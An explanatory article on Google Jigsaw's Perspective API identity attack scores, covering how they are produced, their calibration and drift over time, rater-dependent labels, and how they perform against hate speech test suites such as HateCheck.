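# Perspective API identity attack scores: what they measure, how they are used to compare hateful and non-hateful posts, and their known biases

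## What Perspective API is and what it returns

Perspective API is a free web service that scores short texts for qualities such as rudeness, insult and hostility towards someone's identity. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, launched it in February 2017 and will switch it off on 31 December 2026. An API (application programming interface) lets one program send requests to another and get replies. For example, a newspaper's comment system can send Perspective API a reader's comment and get back a number between 0 and 1 for each quality. Jigsaw calls these qualities "attributes".

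Jigsaw built Perspective API for people who moderate comments. Researchers soon began using it to score thousands or millions of posts and compare the results, sometimes to show that one set of posts is more hateful than another. Identity attack is the attribute closest to hatefulness.

### Origins and intended use

Jigsaw began in 2010 as Google Ideas and took its present name in 2016. In *The fabrics of machine moderation*, Rieder and Skop (2021) used interviews, documentation and public code to reconstruct how Perspective API came about. They trace it to a meeting between Jigsaw's Conversation AI group and women targeted by Gamergate, a harassment campaign that grew out of video-game culture. The meeting gave the group the idea that abuse drives people out of conversations. The group also cited a Pew Research Center finding that 27% of American internet users had decided against posting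 something after seeing someone harassed. Human moderators could help but could not read every comment, so the group turned to machine learning. This history explains why the service's definition of toxicity refers to people leaving a discussion.

Google's Counter Abuse Technology team worked with Jigsaw on Perspective API, according to Jigsaw's *Research* page, and outside partners supplied much of the material. Some comments came from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors argue about articles. The New York Times provided 16 million moderated comments going back to 2007.

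Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* lists three uses for the scores: giving feedback to commenters, helping moderators review comments, and letting readers filter comments. Talk, comment software that many publishers have used, applies the scores in the first two ways. According to Coral Project's *Toxic Comments*, Talk warns a commenter whose text scores above 0.8 for toxicity and lets them rewrite it. If the new version still scores above 0.8, Talk holds it for a moderator to decide.

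Jigsaw advised against making decisions from the scores alone. An early project page by Conversation AI warned against automated moderation because "the models make too many errors". Rieder and Skop found that the documentation also discouraged "character judgment", meaning scores that become part of a user's profile. The advice matters for research too, because a wrong score takes a newsroom moderator a few seconds to deal with, but in a study of a million posts nobody reads most of them, and the wrong scores are included in the average.

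According to Jigsaw's *Supporting Online Conversations at Scale with AI*, more than 1,000 partners have used Perspective API, at a rate of almost two billion times a day, and it allowed the Times to triple the number of articles open to comments.

### One request

A user first obtains a key through a Google Cloud account. According to Google's developer documentation, a request contains the text, the attributes to score, and, optionally, the text's language. If the user omits the language, the service tries to detect it. If detection fails or the service does not support the language, it returns an error instead of a score. The service may store the text by default, but the user can ask Google to delete it after scoring.

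The API returns a "summary score" for each requested attribute, which covers the whole text. Some models can also score separate parts of the text. In Google's tutorial *Get started with Perspective API*, a friendly greeting gets a low toxicity score and another sample comment gets 0.9. A researcher who wants identity attack scores changes the attribute name in the request and sends one request per post, which gives one score for each post.

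Rieder and Skop found that Perspective API classifies every text on its own, even though its technical description includes a field for context, such as the article or comment to which the text replies. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) report in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* that the system scores only the first 501 characters of each input, a limit missing from the published documentation. A long post's score may therefore reflect only its polite opening, even if the post later turns hateful.

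Jigsaw's documentation describes the score as the likelihood that a reader would perceive the attribute in the text. *Polarized Patterns of Language Toxicity and Sentiment of Debunking Posts* (2025) interprets a toxicity score of 0.7 as meaning that 7 out of 10 people would find the comment toxic. Rieder and Skop point out that the score, read this way, does not measure severity. A post scoring 0.9 is more likely to be perceived as toxic than one scoring 0.6, but is not necessarily more vicious. Hartmann and colleagues doubt even the 7-in-10 reading. They hold that the score corresponds neither to severity nor to agreement among raters, the people who label texts for training or testing a model.

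### The six main attributes

Jigsaw gives each attribute a definition of a sentence or two. The documentation of garak, an open-source program for testing language models, reproduces them:

| Attribute | Official definition |
|---|---|
| Toxicity | A comment that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and "likely to make people leave a discussion" |
| Severe toxicity | A comment that is "very hateful, aggressive, disrespectful", or for some other reason very likely to make a user leave or fall silent; much less sensitive to mild cases such as friendly swearing |
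| Identity attack | "Negative or hateful comments targeting someone because of their identity" |
| Insult | A comment that is "insulting, inflammatory, or negative" towards one person or several |
| Threat | A text that describes an intention to "inflict pain, injury, or violence" on a person or a group |
| Profanity | "Swear words, curse words, or other obscene or profane language" |

The attributes overlap, and one text can score high on several. Calling a referee a moron is an insult, but calling him a moron because he is Catholic is, by these definitions, also an identity attack. The reason for the hostility distinguishes identity attack from the other attributes. The definition doesn't list which identities count, and it covers "negative" comments, a much lower bar than "hateful". Hartmann and colleagues criticize Jigsaw more broadly for never explaining how the attributes relate to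 one another or to toxicity, or whether the set is complete.

Identity attack scores from the first years of Perspective API came from a less tested model than later scores did. The manual of the *perspective package* for the statistics language R preserves older official wording that lists identity attack among the experimental models, which Jigsaw had trained on less data and tested less thoroughly than the toxicity model. By 2021, when Rieder and Skop wrote, identity attack had reached production status, Jigsaw's label for models fit for everyday use.

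Perspective API has other attributes beyond the six, most of them for English only. One covers sexually explicit language. Several others, such as "attack on author", "incoherent" and "likely to reject", derive from the New York Times data and reflect the newspaper's moderation habits.

### Hate speech, thresholds and errors

Hate speech attacks people for a protected characteristic such as race, religion or sexual orientation. Definitions vary between studies, but all of them distinguish it from general rudeness. A passenger who swears about a late train is rude but doesn't attack anyone's identity. Under most definitions, a calm paragraph arguing that some ethnic group is unfit to vote is hate speech, even if it contains no rude words. Perspective's toxicity score was meant to detect rudeness, and its identity attack score comes closer to detecting hate speech.

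The service returns a number, so researchers who need a yes-or-no label choose a threshold above which they count a post as an identity attack. The threshold varies. *When Technically Plausible Advice Is Unsafe* (2026), a study of advice about technology-facilitated abuse, scored 10,845 English Reddit comments on all six attributes and counted anything above 0.5 as positive. *Identifying Different Layers of Online Misogyny* (2022) reports that Google recommends 0.7. Talk's default for toxicity is 0.8.

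Any threshold will misclassify some posts. In a hypothetical collection of 1,000 posts, 50 are hateful, so the base rate (the true share of hateful posts) is 5%. A threshold might correctly flag 40 of the 50 hateful posts and wrongly flag 95 of the 950 others.

- Recall is the share of hateful posts that the threshold catches: 40 of 50, or 80%.
- The false positive rate is the share of non-hateful posts that it flags by mistake: 95 of 950, or 10%.
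- Precision is the share of flagged posts that really are hateful: 40 of 135, or about 30%.

A higher threshold flags fewer posts. The false positive rate and recall both fall or stay the same. Precision usually rises, but not always.

Precision also depends on the collection, which surprises many people on first meeting. In symbols, with recall *r*, false positive rate *f* and base rate *b*:

precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

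If half of the 1,000 posts are hateful, and recall stays at 80% and the false positive rate at 10%, the threshold flags 400 hateful posts and 50 others. Precision rises from 30% to 89%, even though the classifier is the same. Researchers can therefore learn little about precision on ordinary social media, where hateful posts are a small minority, from a good precision figure on a test set in which half the texts are hateful.

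### How researchers came to use it

Jigsaw invited research from the start, and Conversation AI's early page listed supporting research as one reason for opening access. The team published collections of labelled comments, including about 100,000 from Wikipedia with ten annotations each and roughly two million from Civil Comments, a commenting platform that closed in 2017. It also ran three public competitions on Kaggle, a site where programmers compete to build the best model, and about 4,500 teams entered the first.

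Hartmann and colleagues systematically counted the research that followed. They searched three literature databases, found 768 records, removed duplicates and off-topic papers, and then read the relevant passages in 397 full texts. The first author labelled each paper by hand. A language model's labels, used as a cross-check, matched the first author's on 97% of decisions about whether a paper belonged and 80% of decisions about its type. The final count was 241 papers, including 12 found by following citations.

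Of these, 18 critique the service itself. Another 83 use it as a baseline for testing a new classifier or dataset. The other 140 use its scores as a measurement. Of those, 50 are social science studies of online discourse, 29 filter text that scored as toxic out of language models' training data, and 61 evaluate what language models write.

Well over half of the papers used the service as a measuring tool without testing it. The count probably underrepresents social science, because half of the records came from the ACL Anthology, an archive of computational linguistics, and only 14 came from Web of Science, which covers many more disciplines.

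Perspective API spread largely because it was free and convenient. It accepted raw text and responded in about a tenth of a second, and Jigsaw would raise a user's quota on request. It covered 18 languages, including Arabic, Chinese and Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English, when many research classifiers handled only English. The names of Google and the New York Times also helped. Better options were scarce, too. Hartmann and colleagues cite a test on real-world posts in which Perspective API detected hate speech poorly but still outperformed the academic models.

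After a few years, Perspective API continued to spread through habit. Widely used language model benchmarks, including RealToxicityPrompts and HELM, included its scores, so researchers who wanted results comparable with earlier work had a reason to use it too. Hartmann and colleagues conclude that it became the standard because it was already the common point of reference, not necessarily because it was the most valid measure.

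### The closure

By January 2026 Jigsaw had announced that it would shut down Perspective API, with 31 December 2026 as the last day of service (*Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*). Its stated reason is that AI capabilities have evolved and there is "less demand for a standalone tool specific to this area". Jigsaw handled requests for access and larger quotas only until February 2026. It offers no direct help with moving to another tool, though it mentions that others have built tools inspired by Perspective API.

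This means publishers need to find another moderation tool. Researchers lose the ability to rescore an old collection and check whether a published comparison holds, except where someone has kept the scores. Hartmann and colleagues have kept them for 5.9 million text snippets from 77 datasets.

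## How an identity attack score is produced

Identity attack scores are based on people's answers to questions about comments they read. Jigsaw turned these answers into fractions, trained a model to predict the fractions for new texts, and rescaled the model's output into the scores that users receive.

### The labels

Civil Comments, a collection of reader comments on news articles, gives the clearest public view of the labels. Crowdworkers, people paid to do small online tasks, rated the comments for toxicity and for narrower qualities, including identity attack. For 22% of the comments, they also recorded which identities the text mentions.

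*Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022) describes the questionnaire Jigsaw has used for this kind of rating. For toxicity, a rater chooses from "very toxic" (−2), "toxic" (−1), "unsure" (0) and "not toxic" (1). The identity attack question has only three answers, scored from −1 (the comment attacks someone's identity) to 1.

Jigsaw trains its toxicity models on the share of raters who answered "toxic" or "very toxic". If three out of ten did, the label is 0.3. The Civil Comments data also record identity attack as the fraction of raters who saw one. An "unsure" answer lowers the toxicity fraction as much as "not toxic" does, and "very toxic" raises it no more than "toxic" does. For identity attack, raters could not mark one attack as worse than another.

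The instructions to raters also differ from Jigsaw's public definition, at least for toxicity. Under the public definition, a toxic comment is rude or unreasonable and also likely to drive people away. Hartmann and colleagues found that the instruction sheet lets raters mark a comment as toxic if either condition holds, so the model learned a broader category than users expect. The evidence is not entirely consistent, because Goyal and colleagues cite the same sheet but quote the question as requiring both conditions.

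The identity attack question that Goyal and colleagues quote matches the public definition word for word. That definition mentions only "someone", while the definitions of insult and threat mention groups as well as individuals. Raters therefore have to decide for themselves whether "immigrants are ruining this town" targets someone.

### How the raters' own identity matters

According to Hartmann and colleagues, Jigsaw never documented who its raters were. This is a problem if different people rate the same comment differently, which Goyal and colleagues tested. They used an outside company to recruit three pools of American raters aged 18 to 35: African Americans, LGBTQ people, and a control pool of people who identified as neither. Candidates had to answer at least 75% of the screening questions correctly. Five raters from each pool rated each of 25,500 comments from Civil Comments, which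 gave 382,500 annotations. A third of the comments mentioned African Americans, a third mentioned LGBTQ people, and a third were chosen without regard to either.

On average, the pools differed little. The control pool's odds of calling a comment an identity attack were 0.905 times those of the LGBTQ pool (95% confidence interval 0.886 to 0.925) and 0.942 times those of the African American pool (0.923 to 0.962). Odds are the chance of a yes divided by the chance of a no. If the control pool marked 10% of comments as identity attacks, the LGBTQ pool would mark about 10.9% and the African American pool about 10.6%.

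The pools differed much more on individual comments than on average. On 6.2% of comments, the LGBTQ pool's average answer about identity attack was at least one point away from the control pool's, on a scale that spans two points. The figure for the African American pool was 5.7%. These disagreements ran in both directions, so they nearly cancel in the overall average. With five raters per pool, some of them must be due to chance, and Goyal and colleagues had no second control pool to show how many.

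The published examples suggest that many of the disagreements between the two groups of raters are not due to chance. One sarcastic comment suggested that a suspect was "not brown enough" to count as a terrorist. Every control rater found it toxic, and no African American rater did. The reverse was true of a comment pointing out that a news story had left out the race of a black killer and his white victims. Perspective API gave the two comments toxicity scores of 0.56 and 0.38, respectively, both closer to the control raters' answer.

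Of the comments on which the pools disagreed strongly about toxicity, 71% mentioned an identity, compared with about 49% of those on which they agreed. The labels are therefore least consistent for the kind of text that identity attack scores are meant to measure, which matters a great deal when comparing posts about different groups. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, by Kumar, Kelley and colleagues, also found that ratings depended on the rater. In its survey of 17,280 people, LGBTQ+ people, young adults and people who had experienced harassment were more likely than others to flag a random comment from Reddit, Twitter or 4chan as toxic.

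Goyal and colleagues also trained a separate model on each pool's toxicity ratings. They compared the three models with Perspective API by AUC, the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen toxic text higher than a randomly chosen non-toxic one.

| Test set | Control model | LGBTQ model | African American model | Perspective API |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments | 0.903 | 0.869 | 0.914 | 0.974 |
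| HateCheck | 0.746 | 0.792 | 0.709 | 0.664 |

HateCheck is a set of short sentences that researchers wrote to test hate speech detectors. Perspective API came last on it, behind three small models trained on far less data. Its toxicity score was never meant to detect hate speech, but the small models also learned from toxicity ratings. Who rated the comments can't explain the whole gap, since even the control model beat Perspective API, but it may explain why the LGBTQ model did best.

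### The models

Conversation AI's first public model handled only English and scored only toxicity. The team said it scored a text by its similarity to comments that people had called toxic. Other attributes and languages followed. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees et al., 2022) presented a new design in which a single model handles many languages and reads text character by character.

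Many language classifiers first cut a text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary. These pieces may be of little use to the model if someone writes a slur with a digit in place of a letter or switches from Hindi to English mid-sentence. A character-level model instead learns during training how to group neighbouring characters, so it has a better chance of connecting a disguised slur with its usual spelling. Jigsaw reports that the new model improved results in all areas, especially on emoji and mixed-language text. Hartmann and colleagues report that the training data contained 38 million records. Jigsaw also worked to reduce bias, for instance by adding harmless mentions of identity groups to the training data.

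A researcher can't tell from a score which model produced it. According to Google's 2019 specification of the service, a reply contains the scores, the languages, and any tag the user attached to the request, but not the model's version. Users can also send in corrected scores "as training data", so the judgments of newspapers and other clients may have influenced later models, though how much is unknown. Hartmann and colleagues report that Jigsaw did not document its data sources or labelling procedures, among other things. They have asked Jigsaw to release the model versions for each language and the rater guidelines when the service closes.

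### The 501-character limit

Hartmann and colleagues credit Talas and Hutchings (2023) with discovering the 501-character limit. The scored part of a text is around 80 or 90 words of English. The limit doesn't affect standard tweets, which have at most 280 characters, but Reddit posts, Telegram messages and newspaper comments are often longer.

The length limit can distort a comparison when one group writes longer posts than the other. Text after the cut-off isn't scored, so any attack there is missing from the results. A study of Reddit posts could therefore find less hatefulness in one forum simply because attacks tend to come later in its members' posts.

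Researchers can split a long post into pieces, score each piece, and combine the scores. Taking the highest score gives long posts more chances of a false alarm. If 5% of harmless pieces score above the threshold, and the errors are independent, a harmless post of four pieces has a 19% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95⁴). Averaging avoids this but dilutes the effect of a single hateful sentence in a long post. Either method is reasonable if the study uses it for both groups and reports how many posts in each exceed the length limit.

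### From the model's output to the score

Google's specification distinguishes a "raw" score, which comes straight from the model, from the "probability" score that users get by default. It describes the probability score as the "level of confidence in the attribute label". Jigsaw interprets the score as the likelihood that a reader perceives the attribute. This fits the training, because a model that perfectly predicted the fraction of raters who answer yes would output that likelihood. The conversion from the raw score to the probability score complicates this interpretation.

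*Recalibrating classifiers for interpretable abusive content detection* (Vidgen, Staton and colleagues, 2020) describes this stage for toxicity. Jigsaw used isotonic regression, which sorts labelled texts by raw score and fits a step function that never decreases. The value of each step is the share of texts in that range of raw scores that have the attribute. As Vidgen and colleagues understood it, Jigsaw mainly wanted 0.8 to remain a useful cut-off for moderators whenever it updated the model. Jigsaw did not publish the full details.

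Hartmann and colleagues, citing a 2017 note by Jigsaw, add that the reference set was half toxic and half non-toxic. Real comment sections contain far less toxicity. Hartmann and colleagues conclude that the scores are uncalibrated. In a calibrated system, about 70% of texts scored 0.7 have the attribute.

It is unclear whether this criticism applies in the same form to identity attack. Vidgen and colleagues discuss only the toxicity score. Hartmann and colleagues discuss the service's scores in general but cite nothing specific to identity attack, and the note they rely on is five years older than the multilingual model.

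There is one hint that the rescaling later varied between languages. *Toxic Bias* (Nogara, Pierri and colleagues, 2023) reports that a few exact values, identical to eight decimal places, made up more than 10% of the toxicity scores for tweets from German-speaking countries. Isotonic regression can produce such repeats because every text on the same step gets the same score. But scores from the other European countries formed a smooth curve, so either Jigsaw treated German differently or the repeats have another cause. Nogara and colleagues suspected an internal fault but could not identify it.

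It is safest to treat identity attack scores as a rough ranking of texts rather than as probabilities. Even if Jigsaw had calibrated them perfectly on a reference set, they would not be accurate probabilities in a collection with a different share of hateful posts.

### What 0.8 means in an ordinary collection

Suppose an identity attack score of 0.8 is accurate for a set in which half the texts are identity attacks, meaning that 80% of the texts with that score are attacks. Attacks then outnumber other texts by 4 to 1 at that score. Since the set contains equal numbers of both, an attack is four times as likely as any other text to score 0.8.

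Now take a collection with a base rate of 1%, so that there are 99 harmless posts for every attack. The odds for a post scored 0.8 become 4 × 1/99, or 4 to 99. Its chance of being an attack is 4 in 103, or about 4%. In general, for a score *s* that is correct on a balanced set and a base rate *b*:

probability = *sb* / (*sb* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *b*))

| Score | Base rate 1% | Base rate 5% | Base rate 10% | Base rate 50% |
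|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1% | 5% | 10% | 50% |
| 0.7 | 2% | 11% | 21% | 70% |
| 0.8 | 4% | 17% | 31% | 80% |
| 0.9 | 8% | 32% | 50% | 90% |
| 0.99 | 50% | 84% | 92% | 99% |

The formula assumes that attacks and harmless posts in the new collection each have the same spread of scores as in the balanced set. Real collections differ in topic and style, so the table illustrates the size of the problem, but researchers can't apply it directly as a correction.

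The same score can therefore mean different things when comparing two groups. If 10% of posts in one group and 1% in the other are attacks, a post scored 0.8 has a 31% chance of being an attack in the first group and a 4% chance in the second. The average score is also a bad estimate of how common attacks are. A thousand harmless posts that each score 0.2 have the same average as 200 attacks that each score 1 mixed with 800 posts that score 0.

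Vidgen and colleagues measured how closely toxicity scores matched the probability that a real post was toxic. They collected 8.93 million tweets that mentioned or replied to candidates in the 2017 British general election, and drew 1,000 spread evenly across the range of scores. Five trained annotators labelled each tweet using Jigsaw's definition of toxicity. A tweet scoring about 0.7 had only about a 20% chance of being labelled toxic by a majority of annotators. The researchers then fitted a curve to convert scores into probabilities, which reduced the average squared error on held-back tweets from 0.25 to 0.06.

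The scores nevertheless ordered the tweets well, with an AUC of 0.899. Recalibration corrects the scores but leaves that order essentially unchanged. The corrected scores also depend on who labels the tweets. One annotator found 12 toxic tweets in the sample and another found 103, even though all five used the same definition. A calibration curve based on one election and five annotators won't transfer to other posts, and this one applies to toxicity as the service scored it in or before 2020. Still, a gap between 70% and 20% is too large for a researcher to assume that identity attack scores don't have a similar one.

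### Why a higher score does not mean a worse attack

Raters answered whether a comment was an identity attack, and the label recorded the fraction who said yes. A model trained on these labels learns to predict how recognizable an attack is. For example, if all ten raters recognize a crude joke about Catholics as an identity attack, its label is 1.0. If only five of them say yes to a politely worded proposal to strip a religious minority of its citizenship, because the other five see a political opinion, its label is 0.5, though most people would consider the proposal far more dangerous.

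Vidgen and colleagues add that a score twice as high doesn't mean a post is twice as likely to be abusive, or that the abuse is twice as strong. If one group of posts averages 0.4 and another 0.2, a researcher can't conclude that the first is twice as hateful. The first group may contain more attacks, or the same number of attacks in blunter language. Researchers who want to study severity need raters to judge it.

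### Retraining and scores from different years

Jigsaw kept changing the models. Its chief executive, Jared Cohen, promised in VentureBeat's *Jigsaw's AI-powered toxic language detector is now processing 500 million requests daily* to "continuously train and retrain our models". Retraining makes sense for moderators, since slurs and coded expressions change, but it means researchers can get different scores for the same text in different years.

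*On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermiş and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect with RealToxicityPrompts, a dataset of about 100,000 sentences from the web. The dataset's creators had scored the sentences with Perspective API before September 2020 and chosen 25,000 from each quarter of the toxicity scale. They then split each sentence into a prompt for a language model to continue and the original continuation. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same texts with the API in February 2023 and counted a prompt as toxic if it scored above 0.5.

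The reported drop in prompts counted as toxic is 49%, but the printed counts, 21,744 before and 11,676 after, give 46%. About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 went the other way. The number of full sentences scoring in the top quarter of the scale fell from 25,000 to 5,228. If Jigsaw's rescaling was meant to keep thresholds stable between updates, it did not succeed on this dataset.

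Scores for the other attributes shifted as well. For each attribute, Pozzobon and colleagues calculated the Wasserstein distance, which here is the average distance that scores must move to turn the old distribution into the new one. It was 0.189 for threat, 0.153 for severe toxicity and 0.097 for toxicity. They don't give the figure for identity attack, but they rank it between toxicity and severe toxicity, so its scores shifted by about 0.1 or more on average.

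This doesn't show that the newer scores were worse, because Pozzobon and colleagues had no human labels to check them against, and many of the old scores may have been false alarms. Some of the largest individual drops were in prompts containing non-American names and places or technical terms such as "Bitcoin", which are unlikely to be toxic. The largest increases seemed to be in prompts containing slurs, so both changes look like improvements.

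Even an improvement to the API can make scores from different years hard to compare. The prompts' average toxicity score fell from 0.29 to 0.19 although their text hadn't changed. If a researcher scored a forum's 2020 posts in 2020 and its 2023 posts in 2023, and the scores shifted as they did for the prompts, toxicity would appear to have dropped by a third even if members wrote exactly as before. The same shift could hide a real increase in hostility.

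Subtracting a fixed amount from the older scores doesn't solve this, because the shift varied from text to text. The words "black" and "white" were prominent among the prompts that lost their toxic label. This is weak evidence that retraining lowered scores more for posts about race, since those words may have been common among toxic prompts to begin with. But if retraining did lower scores more for posts about race than for posts about religion, it would change the difference between the two groups' scores as well as the scores themselves.

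Mixing old and new scores has distorted published rankings. The HELM benchmark added its 37 language models at different dates and kept each one's original toxicity scores. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored all the outputs in April 2023, when the benchmark was only about six months old. This changed 24 positions in the main toxicity ranking and moved one OpenAI model from 35th to 23rd. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary of the research reports that rescoring alone lowered GPT-3's average worst-case toxicity on toxic prompts from 0.75 to 0.62. A researcher who compared a new model's fresh score with GPT-3's old one would have credited the new model with an improvement that came from changes in Perspective API.

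Jigsaw announced some updates in an online group but said that it could not announce all of them and that scores might change without notice. Pozzobon and colleagues found no announcement explaining the largest shifts. They advise researchers to record the scoring date and to rescore older texts before comparing them with new ones. For benchmarks that add models over time, they recommend rescoring a fixed control set of texts with each addition. If the control scores change, Perspective API has changed, and the older results need rescoring too.

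A researcher comparing two groups of posts can score both in the same few days, in random order, so that an unannounced model update partway through affects them equally. If a published study scored its groups months or years apart, only rescoring the original texts together can separate a change in the posts from a change in the model.

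## Identity attack, toxicity and hate speech compared

Hate speech researchers have good reason to use the identity attack score instead of the better-known toxicity score, which also rises with ordinary rudeness. The definition of toxicity refers to people leaving a discussion, which is a poor sign of hatefulness. Hartmann and colleagues cite evidence that toxic posts often keep people engaged. In a field experiment, people spent less time on social media when researchers removed toxic content from their feeds. On Twitter, toxic conversations tended to draw more replies than others.

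### How the definitions differ

Identity attack is not the same as hate speech. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) defines hate speech as abuse aimed at a protected group, or at its members for belonging to it. Its list of protected characteristics broadly follows anti-discrimination laws such as Britain's Equality Act and the US Civil Rights Act. *HateBench* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses the United Nations' definition and also quotes the one behind OpenAI's moderation service. Both teams judged Jigsaw's definition of identity attack close enough to their own definition of hate speech to treat identity attack as a hate speech score.

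| Definition | What counts | Which identities |
|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw's identity attack | Negative or hateful comments | Any (no list) |
| Röttger and colleagues | Abuse | Age, disability, gender identity, family status, pregnancy, race, national or ethnic origin, religion, sex, sexual orientation |
| United Nations | Attacks, and pejorative or discriminatory language | Religion, ethnicity, nationality, race, colour, descent, gender "or other identity factor" |
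| OpenAI's moderation service | Content that expresses, incites or promotes hate | Race, gender, ethnicity, religion, nationality, sexual orientation, disability, caste |

Under Jigsaw's wording, a sneer at vegans or estate agents may be an identity attack if the reader considers diet or profession an identity. It isn't hate speech under Röttger and colleagues' definition, because their list includes neither. Whether it is hate speech under the United Nations definition is arguable, because the last phrase of that definition is open-ended.

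Jigsaw also counts merely negative comments as identity attacks, even "Catholics can't sing", which few moderators would remove as hate speech. Legal definitions are often much narrower. Article 20 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty, requires states to prohibit advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that amounts to incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence. Whether a post incites anyone depends on who wrote it, for whom and when. Perspective API scores only the words, so it can't determine whether a post breaks such a law.

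A tighter definition might not have made the labels much more precise, because many people do not separate rudeness from prejudice. *Misreading uncivil and intolerant antiimmigration content in digital spheres* reports a survey of 4,041 people in Austria, France, Hungary and Sweden, who rated anti-immigration content as more intolerant, as well as more uncivil, when it was rude. If Jigsaw's raters did the same, the training labels for identity attack partly reflect rudeness that the score should ignore.

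### HateCheck

HateCheck, the set of short test sentences, gives a better idea of what the identity attack score responds to in practice than a comparison of definitions, which only shows what a score is supposed to measure. Perspective's toxicity score did badly on HateCheck in Goyal and colleagues' comparison.

To build HateCheck, Röttger and colleagues interviewed 21 employees of 16 British, German and American organisations that deal with online hate, and asked what detectors get wrong. From the interviews and earlier research they drew up 59 kinds of test case. They kept 29, all of which use English text on its own and have a clear right answer. They left out jokes, for example, because whether a joke is hateful depends heavily on the reader's values.

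Eighteen of the 29 kinds are hateful. The other eleven consist of non-hateful cases that closely resemble hateful ones. For example, "I love immigrants" differs by one word from "I hate immigrants". Most cases come from templates that the researchers filled with each of seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. Five trained annotators checked each case. The researchers dropped every case on which more than one annotator disagreed with the intended label, along with others from the same templates. That left 3,728 cases, 69% of them hateful.

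In December 2020 they scored all the cases for identity attack and applied a threshold of 0.5. This gave the right label for 89.5% of the hateful cases but only 48.2% of the non-hateful ones. The results varied enormously by kind:

| Kind of test case | Hateful? | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Direct threats against a group | Yes | 100% |
| Dehumanizing statements, such as calling a group a pest | Yes | 98.6% |
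| Implied contempt, such as refusing ever to date a member of a group | Yes | 85.0% |
| Slurs used as insults | Yes | 66.0% |
| Swearing at nobody in particular | No | 98.0% |
| Abuse of an individual without reference to a group | No | 84.6% |
| Neutral statements that name a group | No | 84.1% |
| Abuse of unprotected groups, such as artists or capitalists | No | 62.9% |
| Positive statements that name a group | No | 54.0% |
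| Negated hate, such as "No Muslim deserves to die" | No | 3.8% |

Identity attack meets the most basic requirement for a hate speech score because it mostly does not flag swearing or personal abuse. It also detects hate that contains no swear words. It flags more than a third of attacks on unprotected groups, but some of these may fit Jigsaw's definition of an identity attack.

High scores for the negated sentences are harder to justify under any definition. These sentences combine a group's name with violent or contemptuous words, and that combination apparently raises the score even when "no" reverses its meaning. Positive statements contain no hostile words, yet nearly half of them crossed the threshold, perhaps because strong feelings about a group are often negative in the training comments. Röttger and colleagues also found that most counterspeech (speech that criticises or answers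 hate) and most reclaimed slurs counted as hateful.

These percentages don't apply to ordinary posts, because HateCheck's sentences average nine words and the non-hateful ones are deliberately difficult. On a random sample of social media posts, most of which have nothing to do with any identity group, the false positive rate should be far below 52%. HateCheck can reveal a detector's weaknesses, but Röttger and colleagues point out that a good result doesn't show that the detector works well in general. The results also predate the multilingual model that Jigsaw described in 2022. A follow-up, *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022), covers ten languages and leaves out reclaimed slurs, which have no direct equivalent in most of them.

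### Identity attack against toxicity on GPT-HateCheck

Template sentences are clear but repetitive, and people rarely write "I hate" followed by a plural noun. In *GPT-HateCheck* (2024), Jin, Wanner and Shvets had GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, write more varied messages. They told it to act as a crowdworker on a hate speech research project and write messages of a given kind about a given group. A second model, trained to judge whether one statement follows from another, then checked whether each message fitted its intended kind. The test covers the same seven groups as HateCheck and 24 of its 29 kinds of message. It leaves out the five that involve disguised spellings, which the researchers considered a general problem for text classifiers and not specific to hate speech.

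Jin, Wanner and Koya (2024), in *Disentangling Hate Across Target Identities*, used these messages to compare the two scores directly. Each group has between 606 and 741 messages. Identity attack was more accurate for all seven:

| Group | Toxicity | Identity attack | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 64.6% | 73.1% | 8.5 |
| Trans people | 77.2% | 89.7% | 12.5 |
| Gay people | 86.4% | 89.5% | 3.1 |
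| Black people | 74.8% | 87.9% | 13.1 |
| Disabled people | 69.7% | 70.7% | 1.0 |
| Muslims | 89.2% | 93.6% | 4.4 |
| Immigrants | 55.9% | 68.9% | 13.0 |

Identity attack's average lead over toxicity is about 8 points. For disabled people the lead is only six or seven messages, which could easily be chance, but for immigrants it is nearly 90 messages. About two thirds of all the messages are hateful, so a program that called every message hateful would be right that often. By that standard, toxicity did very badly on messages about immigrants, and identity attack was not much better than useless. Identity attack's accuracy also varies far more between groups here than on HateCheck, where it was about 80% for each. One reason is recall, which ranged from 55% for hateful messages about disabled people to 97% for those about black people.

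Jin and colleagues found that the two scores differed most on three kinds of non-hateful message, all of which received high toxicity scores and low identity attack scores:

- **Non-hateful profanity.** In one example, the writer swears about how much they hate Mondays.
- **Abuse of individuals.** One message calls the reader a loser and tells them to kill themselves, but mentions no group.
- **Reclaimed slurs.** One message sends love to the women in the writer's life, using a word that is often an insult to women.

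The message urging suicide is abusive, so a high toxicity score for it is correct. The score is misleading only when a researcher uses it to measure hate speech. In a comparison of two forums, the one with more personal quarrels would then appear more hateful towards minorities.

These disagreements probably don't explain all of identity attack's lead, because accuracy for a group is measured only on messages about that group, which excludes a complaint about Mondays. Some of the lead may come from calmly worded hate that the toxicity score misses, but Jin and colleagues do not break down the comparison by kind of message.

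They also tested whether detectors mistake negative emotion for hate, using another language model to label the emotions. Identity attack correctly classified 95% of non-hateful messages with a positive emotion and 83% of those with a negative one. HateBERT, an academic detector, correctly classified 91% and 32%. Identity attack therefore seems to measure more than a text's general mood, though a sad or angry post about a group is still more likely to be wrongly flagged than a cheerful one.

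Some of the labels in GPT-HateCheck are doubtful. One of its examples of abuse against an unprotected group calls for the eradication of heterosexuals and is labeled "non-hateful", although HateCheck lists sexual orientation as a protected characteristic. Recognizing this example as hate speech would lower a detector's score. Another example, meant to show a reclaimed slur, contains no slur. A few bad labels can't account for a lead of 13 points, but they are another reason to give little weight to a lead of one or three points.

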